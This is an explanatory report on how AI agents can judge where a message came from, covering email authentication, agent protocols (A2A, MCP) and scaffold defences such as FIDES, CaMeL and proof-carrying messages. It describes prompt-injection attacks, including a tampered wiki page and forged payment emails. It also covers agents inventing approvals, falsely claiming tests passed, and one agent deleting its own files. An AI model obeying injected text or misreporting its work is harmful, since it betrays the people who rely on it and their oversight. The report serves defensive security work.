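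Wilson and colleagues point out that under the original grades, a protocol can't achieve agreement on data without also achieving agreement on who is talking to whom. Many protocols need only agreement on data. When a browser opens a secure connection using TLS, for example, it authenticates the website, but the website usually can't identify the visitor. Wilson and colleagues therefore add one-way versions of the two strongest grades, in which B must have used the same data but need not have known that it was dealing with A.

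If Dana signs an email that says "finance approves payment of £1,000 on invoice 4471" but names no recipient, the email reaches only one-way non-injective agreement. If a subsidiary has its own payments agent and its own invoice 4471, someone could send the approval meant for one agent to the other. Putting the agent's name in the signed text raises the email to non-injective agreement, and adding a nonce that the agent accepts only once raises it to injective agreement.

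Injective agreement still doesn't guarantee that a message is recent. An attacker could hold back an approval that Dana signed in October and deliver it for the first time in December, and the agent would have accepted it only once. Wilson and colleagues confirm Lowe's suggestion that nonces can solve this problem too, provided they are unpredictable as well as unique. If an attacker could predict the agent's next nonce, they could get Dana to sign it in advance.

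When somebody describes a message as authenticated, it therefore helps to ask which grade they mean. According to Wilson and colleagues, one formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3 proved a property equivalent to one-way non-injective agreement. That proof didn't rule out replay attacks on TLS, though it didn't show that they are possible either.

Injective agreement with a fresh nonce justifies the beliefs on the list up to "they did so recently and for me". All four grades refer to B by name, so they presuppose that the key is B's. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the protocol-checking program Tamarin Prover, makes this explicit by excluding from every grade cases where an attacker has obtained the key of a party assumed to be honest. No grade covers whether Dana wrote the words, meant them or had the authority to approve the payment.

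### What email checks establish

The original protocol for sending email let anyone put any author's name on a message. *FakeBehalf* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the three most widely used extensions for fixing this.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain that the sending server gave when it connected, and checks whether the sending server's network address is on it. That domain may differ from the one the reader sees as the author's.

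In DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side signs selected header fields and a hash of the body, and the receiving server checks the signature using the public key from the domain's published records. A valid signature shows that those parts have not changed since a holder of the domain's key signed them.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain of the author's address in the From field to align with a domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

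Suppose the email about invoice 4471 passes DMARC for the company's own domain. The agent can then believe that the company's mail system sent it, or at least that the company authorised whatever did. But SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't check the part of the address before the @. The name "dana" there reliably indicates Dana's account only if the company's server stops employees from sending mail under each other's names, and even then someone else could have been using her account. DKIM also uses no nonce from the recipient, so it doesn't prevent replays.

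Passing the checks means even less if the agent doesn't know which domain passed. An impostor can register a domain, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and pass all three, as the attacker does in Ma and colleagues' threat model. They explain that mail programs don't show the results clearly, so users may not notice that a different domain passed from the one they expected. An agent would have the same problem if its scaffold gave it only the message "this email passed authentication".

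If the mail tool gives the agent a display name but leaves out the address and the check results, the agent knows only that somebody sent text to the inbox, even if the company's server had good evidence about the domain. The display name is free text, so the sender can type "Dana (Finance)" there whatever the address is.

An email's optional Sender field can also mislead. It names a delegate, such as an assistant, who sends the message on the author's behalf, and none of the three checks validates it. When Ma and colleagues showed 50 people versions of an email with different delegate information, misleading information led half of them to judge a spoofed email legitimate. They also developed attacks that make the person in the forged field appear to be the author, with no warning. These worked against half of the 16 mail providers and all 20 mail programs they tested.

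### From Dana's key to Dana's authority

Dana's laptop calculates the signature with her private key, so the signature shows only that the combination of Dana, her laptop and her mail program produced the message. Shearer calls such a combination a "principal", meaning all the people and computers that together perform a role in a protocol. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) gives the example of a user whose smart card signs a temporary key that the workstation generated. Neither the user nor the card may ever have access to the secret half of that key.

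Abadi also distinguishes two uses of authentication: assigning responsibility and assigning credit. A file server that receives a request to delete a file needs to determine whose authority supports the request, while someone running a contest to factor a large number needs to know who deserves the prize. Some protocols are adequate for only one of these purposes. In one of his examples, A signs a temporary public key and uses the matching secret key to sign later messages. An attacker, C, can intercept the public key, sign it too, and then pass off A's messages as C's own. C might win A's prize this way, but doing the same with a request to delete a file would mainly make C responsible for the request.

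A payments agent needs to know who is responsible for an approval. If Dana has authorised an assistant to send approvals from her account, she is responsible for them even though she didn't write them. She may also write an approval that she has no power to give. Abadi notes that proving beyond reasonable doubt who sent a message may not establish responsibility or credit for it. The company therefore needs a record of what Dana may approve and who may act for her, but it doesn't always need to establish that she typed the words.

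### What developers tell their models

Developers publish norms for how their models should treat claims about identity. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* handles most of these claims through roles. Only OpenAI can supply system-level instructions, and the application, not the model, sets each message's role. A user message claiming to come from OpenAI therefore has only a user's authority, and the same claim on a web page has none.

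OpenAI also limits what a genuine system message can do. In one of its examples, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. A user then asks for prohibited content, and the model should refuse because no message can override the highest-level rules. This handles impersonation well, since the model should refuse whether or not OpenAI sent the message and so doesn't have to work out who did.

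In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic addresses impersonation more directly, asking the model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It leaves more to the model's judgment about users. For example, Claude may answer a question about maximum drug doses more freely if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get such answers.

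When it is unclear where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before doing anything that could be harmful. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, which an attacker has edited to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should report what it found and ask whether the user really wants this. Because the user did delegate authority to the page, the assistant has to notice that the directions no longer fit what the user probably meant.

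OpenAI also wants its models to weigh the source. An instruction file in the user's current project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision of the *Model Spec* clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no changes to the rules on untrusted text.

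These norms give the payments agent a sensible default, but it can't use them to determine whether the email came from finance. Asking about instructions that look out of place helps less when a forgery looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes how attackers have moved from simple planted commands to social engineering, and gives an example email that politely refers to materials the reader supposedly flagged at a recent meeting. Stating a norm also doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

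### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence an agent needs depends on what it will do if it believes the message. Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a forgery, and *D* the cost of refusing a genuine request. Acting has a lower expected cost than refusing when:

```
(1 − p) × L  <  p × D,    or equivalently    p / (1 − p)  >  L / D
```

Suppose that refusing to pay a genuine invoice costs the company £20 in late fees. Paying a £1,000 invoice is then justified only if the odds that the request is genuine are better than 50 to 1. For a £100,000 invoice with the same late fee, the odds must be better than 5,000 to 1. If 99 of every 100 emails in Dana's name are genuine, the name alone gives odds of 99 to 1, which is enough for the first invoice but far too low for the second.

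The agent can also phone Dana to check. Suppose the call costs £4 in staff time, causes no late fee and exposes every forgery. The table shows the expected cost of each option when the odds are 99 to 1.

| Invoice | Pay at once | Refuse | Phone Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £1 | £19.80 | £4 |
| £1,000 | £10 | £19.80 | £4 |
| £100,000 | £1,000 | £19.80 | £4 |

Paying at once is cheapest for invoices under £400, and phoning is cheapest above that. So the company should have someone phone Dana about invoice 4471, even though the email is very probably genuine.

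Forgers can change *p*, though. Once they learn that the agent pays invoices under £400 without a call, they can send a hundred requests for £399 each and take £39,900. A company that lets an agent act on weak evidence should therefore limit the total at risk, not just each payment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly describes a scope that the user and the assistant agree on in advance, which can include a maximum cost, an end time and points at which the assistant must stop for approval.

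### Requests for more caution

An unsigned email asks the agent to hold invoice 4471 because the amount looks wrong. If the email is forged and the agent believes it, the company pays late and loses £20. Another unsigned email asks the agent to raise Dana's approval limit to £100,000. If that email is forged, believing it could cost the company £100,000. The loss *L* is much smaller for the first email, so weaker evidence is enough. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should scrutinise requests that unlock behaviours more closely than requests to be more careful.

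The agent has to judge a request by its effects, though, because a request can sound cautious and still give somebody new power. The altered wiki page in OpenAI's example described its directions as security measures. An email might ask the agent to redirect a payment to a new bank account "for security". When a researcher told Doug and Mira to stop listening to a "fake Andy", he presented a transfer of control as a precaution.

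Even a request that really does ask only for caution can cause harm. A competitor who could stop every payment with anonymous warnings would soon damage the company's relations with its suppliers. The agent can reasonably hold one payment for a day on weak evidence while someone checks the warning. Shutting down the whole payment system, or deleting its own files as Ash did, needs much stronger evidence because the harm is larger and harder to undo.

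### Confirming through a separate channel

Confirmation is worthwhile when an action has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, and the agent's evidence doesn't support the belief that the action depends on. If an agent has a valid signature from Dana but no record of the limits of her authority, it should check those limits. Asking her to confirm that she signed would tell it nothing useful.

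The person who sent the request must not control the channel that the agent uses to check it. The agent should use contact details that the company already had on file, not a phone number in the email. The check at Instagram failed because the system sent its code to an address that the attacker had just supplied. An attacker can also gain control of two channels at once. If someone has taken over Dana's laptop, they may control both her email and her chat login, so a call to her phone is a better check.

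The question should include the payment details. "Did you approve £1,000 on invoice 4471, payable to this account?" lets Dana notice a changed amount or account number. If the question is only "Did you send that email?", she might say yes while thinking of a different message. Her answer should also be tied to that question, for instance by a nonce, so that nobody can reuse it for another invoice.

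Asking for confirmation too often weakens the check. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything, and a clerk who has just approved forty routine requests may not read the next one. This is another reason to reserve confirmation for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

Sometimes the usual channel is itself in dispute, as when the researcher claimed that an impostor controlled Andy's accounts. For such cases, the company needs to set up another way to reach Dana beforehand, such as a colleague who can walk over to her desk.

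## How can the software around the model enforce sound beliefs about origin?

The scaffold can verify a signature and refuse a payment regardless of what the model believes about the sender. Published designs vary in how much they use these abilities, and those that use them more depend less on the model's judgment.

### Verifying a message before the model reads it

In the simplest design, the scaffold checks a message's signature, its nonce and the recipient named in the signed text. It then records, outside the transcript, that the holder of the signing key recently sent this message to this agent.

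Ghosh measured how well such checks work with a benchmark of 926 messages between agents. Of these, 712 were lies, such as invented approvals, claims that failed tests had passed, altered evidence and replayed messages. Ghosh modelled several existing protocols from their specifications and counted the lies each would let a receiver accept. One modelled protocol verified a standard signature on each web request, rejected anything outside a 300-second window and stored the nonces it had seen. It accepted 682 of the 712 lies.

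Most of those lies came from the genuine sender, who was authorized to sign, so the signatures worked as intended. The replays are a fairer test, and the receiver caught only 30 of 50. For instance, it kept its nonces in memory, so it accepted ten old messages again after a restart. A company that relies on nonces to avoid paying invoice 4471 twice has to store them somewhere that survives a restart.

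### Identity in A2A and MCP

Agents that belong to different companies need a shared way to identify each other. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document listing its identity, skills, address and login method.

A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes how the owner can sign the card. Software first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The owner signs those bytes. A verifier then fetches the public key from a published set of keys and checks the signature.

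The verifier still needs a reason to trust that set of keys. If the verifier takes the key set's address from the card, an impostor can write a card in a supplier's name, sign it with their own key and give the address of their own key set. The signature will verify, but relying on it is circular, like believing an email's own statement about its sender. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven weaknesses in version 1.0 of the protocol, including trust in these keys. For a related weakness, it proposes that clients accept keys only from trust anchors they have configured themselves.

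Signing is also optional. A valid signature shows who published a card, but not whether the agent has the skills it advertises. A dishonest agent could advertise itself as an invoice checker, receive confidential invoices and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules.

A2A relies on the connection between two agents, not on the card, to authenticate individual messages, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. If Dana's request reaches the payments agent through the purchasing agent, the payments agent can authenticate the purchasing agent, but A2A gives it no way to authenticate Dana.

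Lotfi and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this. A user asks agent A to do a job, A passes it to a dishonest agent B, and B passes it to C, which needs a password or token for an outside service. The request for credentials travels back to the user, who can see only that A is asking. The user supplies them, and B can keep a copy. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that work only for the intended holder.

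They also found a problem in how A2A groups tasks into conversations. A conversation has an identifier but no owner, so any authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task to it. A supplier's agent could add a task to Dana's conversation with the payments agent, which would process it alongside her earlier approvals. The supplier has proved its identity, but the payments agent could still be wrong about whose conversation it is in.

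The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools instead of to other agents. An agent's software gets an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the tool's server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 specification, requires the software to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to check that the token was issued for it. A dishonest server therefore can't take a token issued for itself and use it at the company's bank. Lowe fixed the Needham-Schroeder protocol in a similar way, by adding a name to a message. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the same revision requires the agent's software to check the authorization server's identity when that server's response includes it.

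These rules apply only where developers adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional and covers only connections that use the web protocol HTTP. The software company WorkOS (2026) notes that authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision. Even when a mail server checks tokens, a valid token shows only that the payments agent may read the inbox, not who wrote the emails in it.

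### What formal analysis has found

Researchers now examine agent protocols with model checkers, programs that search the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated rule. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the A2A specification into 929 structured statements, and then into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. Their attacker, like Lowe's intruder, is a legitimate participant. It obeys all the protocol's rules and uses every optional protection, including card signing, so any attack that works exposes a gap in the specification.

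The language models proposed 17 candidate weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed 11 of them by hand. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the specification, proposed nine attacks, but each broke a rule the attacker was supposed to obey. The researchers also built machine-checkable models of three confirmed weaknesses (the ownerless conversations, the lost identities and the false skills). In each case, the checker found an attack against A2A's existing protections and found none after the researchers added their fix.

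Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled five protocols, including A2A and MCP, in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. They found weaknesses in 35 of the 45 applicable checks. Many of these were missing protections that a specification only recommends or never mentions, so they didn't break its rules. In one clear breach, the official MCP development kit did not sanitise what tools return, although MCP requires servers to do so, and five test injections passed through it unchanged. A2A passed the check on binding identities but failed the one on delegation, because an agent could delegate more authority than it had received.

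Zheng and colleagues then combined the protocols in pairs, as real agents do, and 30 of 43 security requirements failed. The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest identity checks of the five, but it too failed when combined with MCP, since a properly identified agent can still deliver harmful text. Often no specification assigned responsibility for preventing the failure. For example, a tool that fetches web pages and a tool that reads private files may both work correctly, yet a command on a page can lead the agent to send the files to a stranger.

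The searches covered at most 12 operations with a few agents and messages. Any flaw the checker finds is a real flaw in the modelled protocol, but a protocol that passes may still fail in a longer run. Zheng and colleagues also published a month before the current MCP revision.

### Labels that follow the data

A second group of designs limits what the agent can do if text fools the model. The scaffold labels each piece of data by its source, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before it performs an action.

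Debenedetti and colleagues published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL uses two models. The first reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the emails and web pages and extracts values from them, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and the company's policies can use these tags to block a tool call. An injected command that reaches the second model can change a value, such as an amount, but can't add a step to the plan.

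The drawback is that the plan must exist before any model reads the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that designs with two models can't handle tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. An agent told to "do what Dana's email asks" can't write a plan until it reads the email.

CaMeL's tags also have a gap, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies. Suppose a plan sets "hold payment" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips that change and "no" keeps its trusted tag, even though whoever wrote the email determined the outcome. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents. It has the same gap and also lets untrusted data influence which of the planned branches the agents follow.

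FIDES, from Microsoft, gives the model more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted. In a more detailed version, the label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data combines the lists:

```
T ⊔ U = U
{Dana} ⊔ {supplier} = {Dana, supplier}
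```

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, send it to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools, or open it. If the model opens it, everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted. For an action with consequences, such as a payment, the policy is:

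```
allow the action only if
label(decision) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(argument n) = T
```

### Dana's payment under FIDES

Suppose the payments company runs its agent on FIDES and the unsigned email about invoice 4471 arrives. The company's standing instruction to pay what finance approves is trusted, but the email isn't.

| Step | What the agent does | Label on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
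| 1 | Reads the standing instruction | T |
| 2 | Fetches the email, which the scaffold stores in a variable | T |
| 3 | Opens the variable to find out what the email asks for | U |
| 4 | Requests a payment of £1,000 on invoice 4471 | U, so the scaffold refuses |

The agent could leave the variable unopened and have the quarantined model extract the invoice number and amount. The agent's decision would still be trusted, but the number and amount would not be, so the scaffold would refuse again. It would refuse even if Dana had really written the email.

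FIDES has an exception for very small pieces of information. A company may let the answer to a yes-or-no question influence an action even if the answer comes from untrusted text, because a single "yes" can't carry a hidden command. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking whether an email requests a meeting. Suppose the payments agent takes the invoice details from the company's trusted ledger and asks only whether the email approves invoice 4471. A stranger could still forge the approval by sending an email that produces a "yes", so the exception is much better suited to scheduling meetings than to approving payments.

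To let Dana's genuine emails through, the scaffold needs a reason to label them as trusted. FIDES adds labels using small programs wrapped around each tool. A wrapper around the mail tool could verify Dana's signature and label her email {Dana}, and the company could set a policy that accepts approvals with that label. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses with DMARC, but in their tests they treated every field an attack could target as untrusted.

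A trusted label doesn't establish that Dana may approve £1,000, or that the agent hasn't already paid. The company has to put those conditions in its policies. Costa and colleagues say FIDES could be extended to also check an agent's past actions.

### How much work the labels prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in which attackers plant commands in emails, files and web pages. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted commands. With the policies enforced, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. These counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, and some attacks that changed only the text of an answer or did something the policies allow.

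The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In banking, the domain closest to the payments company's work, the agent went from completing nearly every task to completing about half. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the scaffold's policy is designed to block most banking actions once the agent has read the file. A better model couldn't complete the tasks blocked this way without breaking the policy. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing its variables or calling tools it didn't need. OpenAI's o1 raised the travel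 score from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably avoid more of these mistakes.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to labels. Companies usually have someone approve each important action by an unprotected agent, such as a payment, and the benchmark scores ignore that person's time. The paper therefore counts how often each agent needs a person. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the scaffold requested approval only for actions that it couldn't clear itself.

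The agent PRUDENTIA plans around the policies it is given, and it cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves time, but the person has to judge the whole email, and endorsing a forged one approves all ten jobs.

Labels also don't correct the model's own mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without opening the descriptions. The scaffold allowed this because the agent had read only trusted data.

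### Messages that carry their evidence

The purchasing agent's message "Dana approved invoice 4471 for £1,000" can be false even if it has a valid signature and a correct label. Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, for this case. In PCM, each claim in a message comes with records that someone other than the sending agent wrote.

The agent's tool calls go through a separate service called an attesting signer. The signer holds all the keys, and it records every call and every human approval in a log that the agent can't write to. When the purchasing agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support its claims, along with a mathematical proof that they are in the log, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver's software checks the signature, the proofs and the records, and gives each claim one of three results:

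- "Proven" means that a record from someone other than the agent establishes the claim.
- "Unproven" means that the evidence is missing or inconclusive, or is only the agent's own report.
- "Failed" means that the claim is malformed, its evidence doesn't verify, or the records don't support it.

The first version covers four kinds of claim: that a test suite passed, that the agent reached a particular host on the network, that it wrote a file, and that a person approved something. Approvals were difficult to handle because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. An early draft accepted the approval record alone, so an agent could name a harmless file-reading step "refund-81-approved", have someone approve it, and cite the approval as permission for a refund. PCM now requires linked records of the approval, the request that the person answered, and the tool call behind that request.

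A linked approval may still be for something else. In an early run of the benchmark, a receiver accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 refund. Ghosh then added a check that compares what the person approved with the request in the message. With that check, the purchasing agent couldn't use Dana's approval of £100 to obtain £1,000.

On the 712 lies, the results were:

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted |
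|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 |
| Signed web requests, log receipts and payment mandates together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Ghosh designed the protocol, the categories of lie and the test, and most of the competing entries are models of the other protocols, not the real software. The ranking is plausible because the other protocols were not designed to check such claims, but PCM would probably do worse on lies that somebody else invented.

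The ten lies that PCM accepted all relied on stale evidence. Tests had passed and later failed, or an agent had written a file and later overwritten it. A PCM record establishes that something happened but not that it is still true. If Dana approves invoice 4471 on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, the purchasing agent can still prove on Wednesday that she approved it. The receiver can limit this risk by refusing evidence older than, say, ten minutes, but then Dana has to confirm her approval more often.

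PCM rejected two of 83 honest messages and marked another 12 as unproven. A message with one claim takes up 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, but the sender first waits about a second for the log to update.

### Memory records that keep source and authority apart

An agent's memory needs similar protection, because an agent that rereads a saved note months later can mistake a stranger's claim for company policy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* proposes records with separate fields for who recorded a statement, when they recorded it, who supposedly made it, when the event happened and which earlier records the statement came from. Each record also has a type, such as observation, quotation, interpretation or model-generated text.

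The agent's note that Dana approves invoices by email would be an interpretation, with the agent as its recorder and the original email as its parent. If the agent summarised the note five times, all five summaries would trace back to that email, so the scaffold would not count them as five sources.

Permissions are in a separate document that only the owner can sign. A sentence in a memory can't change that document, even if it sounds like an order. A trusted program called a gate reads the current permissions and selects which records the model may see for a given decision. The paper proves that to get past this arrangement by altering a record or changing the permissions, an attacker must forge a signature or find two different inputs with the same hash.

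The proof assumes that someone gave each record the right type when saving it and listed all its parents. In an agent that reads ordinary email, a language model would probably have to choose the type, and the proof doesn't cover that step. If the model saves the stranger's email as an observation that Dana approved the invoice, the signatures will protect the record from tampering but won't reveal the mistake.

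### Training the model to keep sources apart

Developers can also change the model itself through instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. The model learns from examples in which a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking one and the correct response follows the higher-ranking one.

StruQ combines training with a filter. The scaffold puts the request and the data into separate parts, marks them with reserved tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. Developers train the model on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to such examples and trains the model to prefer the answer that does what the user asked over the one that obeys the planted command.

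A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle. The word "pay" then has a different embedding in an email than in an instruction. Because the rotation marks every data token, the model doesn't have to depend on a tag from several pages earlier, and an outsider can't remove the mark by writing in a particular style. This directly addresses the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, although the model still has to learn to act on the mark.

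Kolluri and colleagues class this kind of training as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not guarantee that they fail. They note that sophisticated attacks still work. Experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggest one reason, since training a model against one kind of imitation did little to protect it against another.

These methods also teach a model only to separate instructions from data, or higher ranks from lower ones, while the payments company needs to know who sent an email. Dana's email and the stranger's both arrive as data, so even a model that made these distinctions perfectly couldn't tell which one was hers.

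### A verdict the model can ignore

If the scaffold marks a message's origin only with text, an outsider can imitate that text. Even a tag that outsiders can't produce may not help, since models often misjudge tags.

A model may also read a genuine verdict correctly and then not act on it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers to logic problems, and separately let them use those answers. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when checking. In some science problems the figure reached 99.4%. In Llama, the researchers found an internal signal for the verdict, but changing it barely affected the decision. These experiments tested wrong answers, not false senders, but they are a good reason to doubt that a model will refuse a payment just because it has read "signature not verified".

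The tests of FIDES support the same conclusion. With its labels and hidden variables but no enforcement, the agent carried out 21 planted commands, because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted email and continuing as usual. With enforcement, it carried out none, because the scaffold blocked the tool call. The ordinary agent also carried out none with enforcement, even though its model saw all the untrusted text and had no special training.

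The company should therefore make the payment depend on the check. Before sending any money, the scaffold can look in its own records for a verified approval with the same invoice number, amount and payee, and refuse to pay if there isn't one. Then, if the model is wrong about who wrote the email, the company won't lose £1,000.

The scaffold can compare numbers, but it can't determine whether "fine by me" approves an invoice. PCM avoids this problem by putting requests into fixed fields, with amounts as whole numbers of cents, so software can compare them exactly. If Dana approves invoices in a form with fields for the invoice number and amount, her signature covers those fields and nobody has to interpret her prose. The company gives up some of the convenience of an agent that reads ordinary email.

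Research on agent security has paid less attention to this last step. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 80 papers and found that most defences try to protect what an agent believes or plans, while few control what it is permitted to do. PCM's software has a similar gap. Ghosh recommends that the receiver check each message before the model sees it and discard any that fail, but the current A2A gateway forwards PCM messages without checking them.

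### Keys and labels that are wrong

Moving the decision into the scaffold makes mistakes in the scaffold more serious. In PCM, one key signs the messages, the grants of authority and the log. Anyone who steals it can send messages as any agent, invent approvals and fabricate records to support them. Outside witnesses who countersign the log can expose fabricated records, but they don't countersign messages or grants.

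If a signing key is stolen, the company has to revoke it, which also invalidates every genuine message signed with it, and recheck whatever it accepted since the theft. The company must also run the signer where the agent can't reach it. If several copies of the payments agent run under one identity, they need a shared list of nonces, or an attacker could present the same approval to each copy.

Labels can be too permissive or too cautious, and those that are too cautious stop useful work. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent asked for a list of Slack channels it didn't need, which made its later decisions untrusted and blocked the task.

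A label that grants too much trust is harder to notice. Suppose Dana signs an email and pastes in a paragraph from a supplier. The mail wrapper verifies her signature and labels the whole email {Dana}, including the supplier's paragraph. If that paragraph contains new bank details, the agent may use them, and the scaffold will allow the payment because every label passes its checks.
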